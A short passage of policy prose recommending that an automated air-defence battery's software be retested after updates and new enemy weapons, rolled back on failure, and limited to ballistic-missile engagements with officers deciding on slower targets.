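The government should repeat the tests after every significant software update and whenever the enemy introduces a new weapon. If an update fails, the battery should go back to the last version that passed. If no version passes the aircraft test, the exemption can still cover ballistic missiles while officers decide whether to engage anything slower.
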